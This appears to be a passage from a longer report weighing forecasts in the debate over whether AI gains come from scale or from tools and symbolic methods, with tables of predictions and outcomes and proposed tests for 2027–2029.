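Both sides have made forecasts for years, but few of those forecasts named a date and a result that would prove them wrong. Marcus argued against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and again in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Most of the scale side's claims in the table come from quotations in those two articles, so an opponent of scaling helped choose them. Hinton's 2018 remark comes from a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), and the last row comes from Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

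| Who and when | What they said | What would have counted as failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will beat radiologists at reading scans within five years | Radiologists still at least as good in 2021 | Failed, by Marcus's account |
| Hinton, 2018 | Language systems work much better with no built-in knowledge of language | Systems with hand-written grammars doing better | Held |
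| Hinton, November 2020 | Deep learning will "be able to do everything" | He gave no date | No test |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling may be near diminishing returns, and hybrids are the best way forward | He gave no date or measure | No clear test; progress continued, with more use of tools |
| Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, May 2022 | "It's all about scale now!" | Large gains from something other than scale | Depends on what counts as scale |
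| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | People still far better at some kinds of reasoning | Failed: in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Marcus, February 2025 | "Expect a major correction, possibly soon" | He gave no date | Had not come when Anthropic floated in late 2026 |
| Marcus, on former Google chief Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about AI in mathematics | "Pure fantasy" | AI solving major open problems | Failed by October 2026 |

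### Did larger networks need symbols?

Hinton's 2018 claim has held up well. Developers still don't give models a dictionary or a grammar, and models learn both from text. The claim concerns what people build into a network, so the external interpreters that models now call don't contradict it.

The claims by de Freitas and Hinton about scale and deep learning in general are harder to judge. Many of today's products combine a network with a code interpreter, stored files and a harness, which neither slogan would have led anyone to expect. But a developer may add Python just because it does long sums with less compute than a network, so its presence doesn't prove that a larger network would need it. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness with no code tools.

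Marcus also reports that Hinton told European leaders any further money for symbol-manipulating approaches would be "a huge mistake". If that included proof assistants, it was bad advice, since AlphaProof couldn't have trained as it did without the proof assistant Lean. If Hinton meant hand-built reasoning systems that compete with networks, his advice looks much better. In 2022 Marcus's best example of such a system was a purely symbolic program that had beaten the top deep-learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a dungeon game that creates a new map each time. But the leading systems on ARC-AGI-3, which also puts agents in unfamiliar games, have a neural network at their core.

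### Pretraining and the pace of progress

Marcus predicted both that more pretraining alone would disappoint and that AI progress would slow, two claims that are easy to confuse.

The evidence for the claim about pretraining is fairly good. In February 2025, Marcus pointed out that xAI had used 15 times as much computation for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, and that the new model still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. OpenAI then cut the computation for GPT-5's final training run because post-training had become a better use of the money, but that doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

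The claim about pace was wrong. Marcus wrote in the same article that AI companies were making "mild improvements" and that nobody had produced a real leap. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up.

He was more accurate about where the gains would come. He noticed that developers were demonstrating their new reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, where they could generate a lot of verified training data. He doubted that the method would work well on open-ended problems. The rejected research papers and OpenAI's internal figures described earlier give that doubt some support, although models have also improved at open-ended work.

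Marcus assessed the 2022 essay himself in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He conceded that he hadn't foreseen how well OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work, but otherwise judged the essay "bang on". He noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had trained with a "rule-based reward system", which checks answers by fixed rules, and counted this as a win for neurosymbolic AI. If using such a system is enough to make training neurosymbolic, almost all reinforcement learning on mathematics and code qualifies, and hardly any success of the past two years could count against him.

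He also said that in 2022 he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as being about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That was part of it, but he also wrote that deep learning might already be running into limits. Whether scaling can lead to general intelligence is still an open question, but the suggestion that deep learning was reaching its limits in 2022 looks wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Marcus himself calls it a huge advance.

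### The predicted correction

Marcus also argued in February 2025 that price wars and unreliable products would probably stop many AI companies from ever making back their investments. Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, offer a partial check on this prediction. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and that the company made its first operating profit between April and June. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue then reached $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss.

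Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to its business. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that $34 billion of the $42 billion lost in 2025 was an accounting charge. The greater risk is the $518 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy and largely can't cancel. That is more than seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Williams thinks annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments.

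Customers were much more willing to pay than Marcus expected, but nobody yet knows whether investors will get their money back. Knowing that wouldn't settle the argument about scale and tools, because Anthropic sells its models and its harness together.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Epoch AI analysed a separate survey in which 421 people were asked at the start of 2025 to predict that year's results.

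| Prediction | Who made it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
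| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The survey group predicted test scores well and even overestimated one of them. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. So, at least on tests, people who already expected rapid progress were much closer than the experts and superforecasters in Todd's review. Todd says he went wrong partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

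Experts were already underestimating AI progress in 2022. Gizmodo reports that they expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, five years later than it did. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes Chollet, a sceptic, shortening his timelines because researchers had made big progress on what he saw as the main obstacles. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

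None of this shows whether scale or tools produced the gains. The forecasters predicted scores, revenue and dates, and a score can rise for many reasons. In March 2025 Todd expected four drivers to keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent scaffolding. He says all four have kept working so far, but the list covers most of what either camp proposes, and developers worked on all four at once.

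Statistics on past models don't show which side is right either. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds that a model's release date predicts the length of task it can complete better than its training compute does. This suggests that training compute isn't the whole explanation. But newer models also tend to have better algorithms, data and harnesses, so we can't tell from the date which of these accounts for the rest of the improvement.

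### An attempt to forecast gains after training

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to isolate a single source of gains. Davidson and colleagues had reviewed post-training techniques and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. Lifland, Becker and Campos used that review to estimate how fast such gains were growing. They counted techniques that cost no more than 10% as much as the model's original training and made the model no more than 100 times as expensive to run.

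They worked in three steps:

1. They cut each technique's compute-equivalent gain to suit an "average task". WebGPT's browser, for example, had a gain of 20 on question answering, which they reduced to 8 because it helped less with other work.
2. They discounted techniques that overlap. Toolformer had a gain of 7, but much of it duplicated the browser, so they raised 7 to the power 0.3. That gives 1.8, which took the running total for tools from 9 to 16.
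3. They ranked the five kinds of technique by size and combined them. The largest counted in full, the next was raised to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6², and so on.

By October 2023 the totals were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000, while multiplying them would give 860 million. Tools rank last, so they contribute a factor of only 1.4. The table also seems to contain an error, because the total for data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that should add nothing under the stated rule. Correcting this would cut the overall gain to about 19,000.

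The fitted trend was a tenfold gain each year, but other reasonable discounts for overlap gave estimates from 4-fold to 40-fold. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously and said that only experiments could show how well the techniques combine.

Their figures offer a way to check the trend. Llama-7B, a small model from February 2023, took about 4.1 × 10^22 operations to train, and GPT-4 took nearly 500 times as many. If new techniques are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation each year, they would make up that difference in about 2.7 years. By the end of 2026, Llama-7B with every new technique should do about as well on an average task as a similar model trained with GPT-4's computation did with the techniques of early 2024.

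Llama-7B would probably fall far short. It originally scored 10.5% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with about 79% for GPT-4, and Lifland and colleagues expected that on some tasks no technique could raise a weak model above a certain level. A stronger starting model would be a fairer test, but it would have to be compared with a far larger model that used only the old techniques, which developers have little reason to build. The forecast has not yet been checked, and even if it proved right, most of the gain would come from data and from choosing among answers, not from formal tools.

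### What each view implies for 2027 to 2029

A fair test would swap models and harnesses between years. Suppose that in late 2029 the best open model and harness from 2026 score 20% on a set of hard tasks, and the best from 2029 score 80%. Researchers could then run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new harness, with the same spending on each task. Open models suit this test best because developers can't withdraw them. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but anyone can set them in advance.

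| View | New model, old harness | Old model, new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale brings the gains | Above 60% | Below 40% |
| Tools and harnesses bring the gains | Below 40% | Above 60% |
| The two depend on each other | Below 50% | Below 50% |

If both mixed systems scored above 60%, all three views would be wrong for those tasks, because a better model and a better harness would be substitutes for each other.

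A good result for the new model wouldn't prove that scale brings the gains, since its training methods would also have changed. People who expect gains from scale should expect a developer to be able to forecast, before a training run, how ten times the computation will change its scores with everything else unchanged. Their view will have failed if such forecasts are usually wrong by more than ten points, or if the biggest improvements come between models that used similar amounts of computation.

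The weak claim for formal tools implies that at least once by the end of 2029, a new solver, proof library or translator will improve an existing model as much as replacing it with the next generation would. The model's parameters and spending per task must stay the same. The strong claim requires a general-purpose system with symbols built into its reasoning to beat a language model that has the same tools and similar training computation. If nobody has built such a system by the end of 2029, the strong claim will have failed for this period.

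ForecastBench, a public benchmark that tests how well models predict future events, already offers a partial test of harnesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) says the benchmark keeps separate leaderboards for models alone and for systems with any tools or scaffolding their builders choose. In 2025 superforecasters still beat every model. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have since probably caught up, including Cassi, which searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If scale is what matters, models alone should close most of the gap between the leaderboards by the end of 2028. If the gap stays as wide, that would be evidence for harnesses but not for exact symbolic tools, because Cassi's published method relies on search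 and on combining models.

People who think that scale and tools depend on each other should expect a code interpreter to help later models more than earlier ones. Researchers could test this by giving the leading models of 2027, 2028 and 2029 the same problems with and without code, using problems hard enough that even the best score stays below half. The ratio of the score with code to the score without it should rise each year. If it stays the same or falls, better models aren't getting more out of the tool, and the central claim of this view will have failed.
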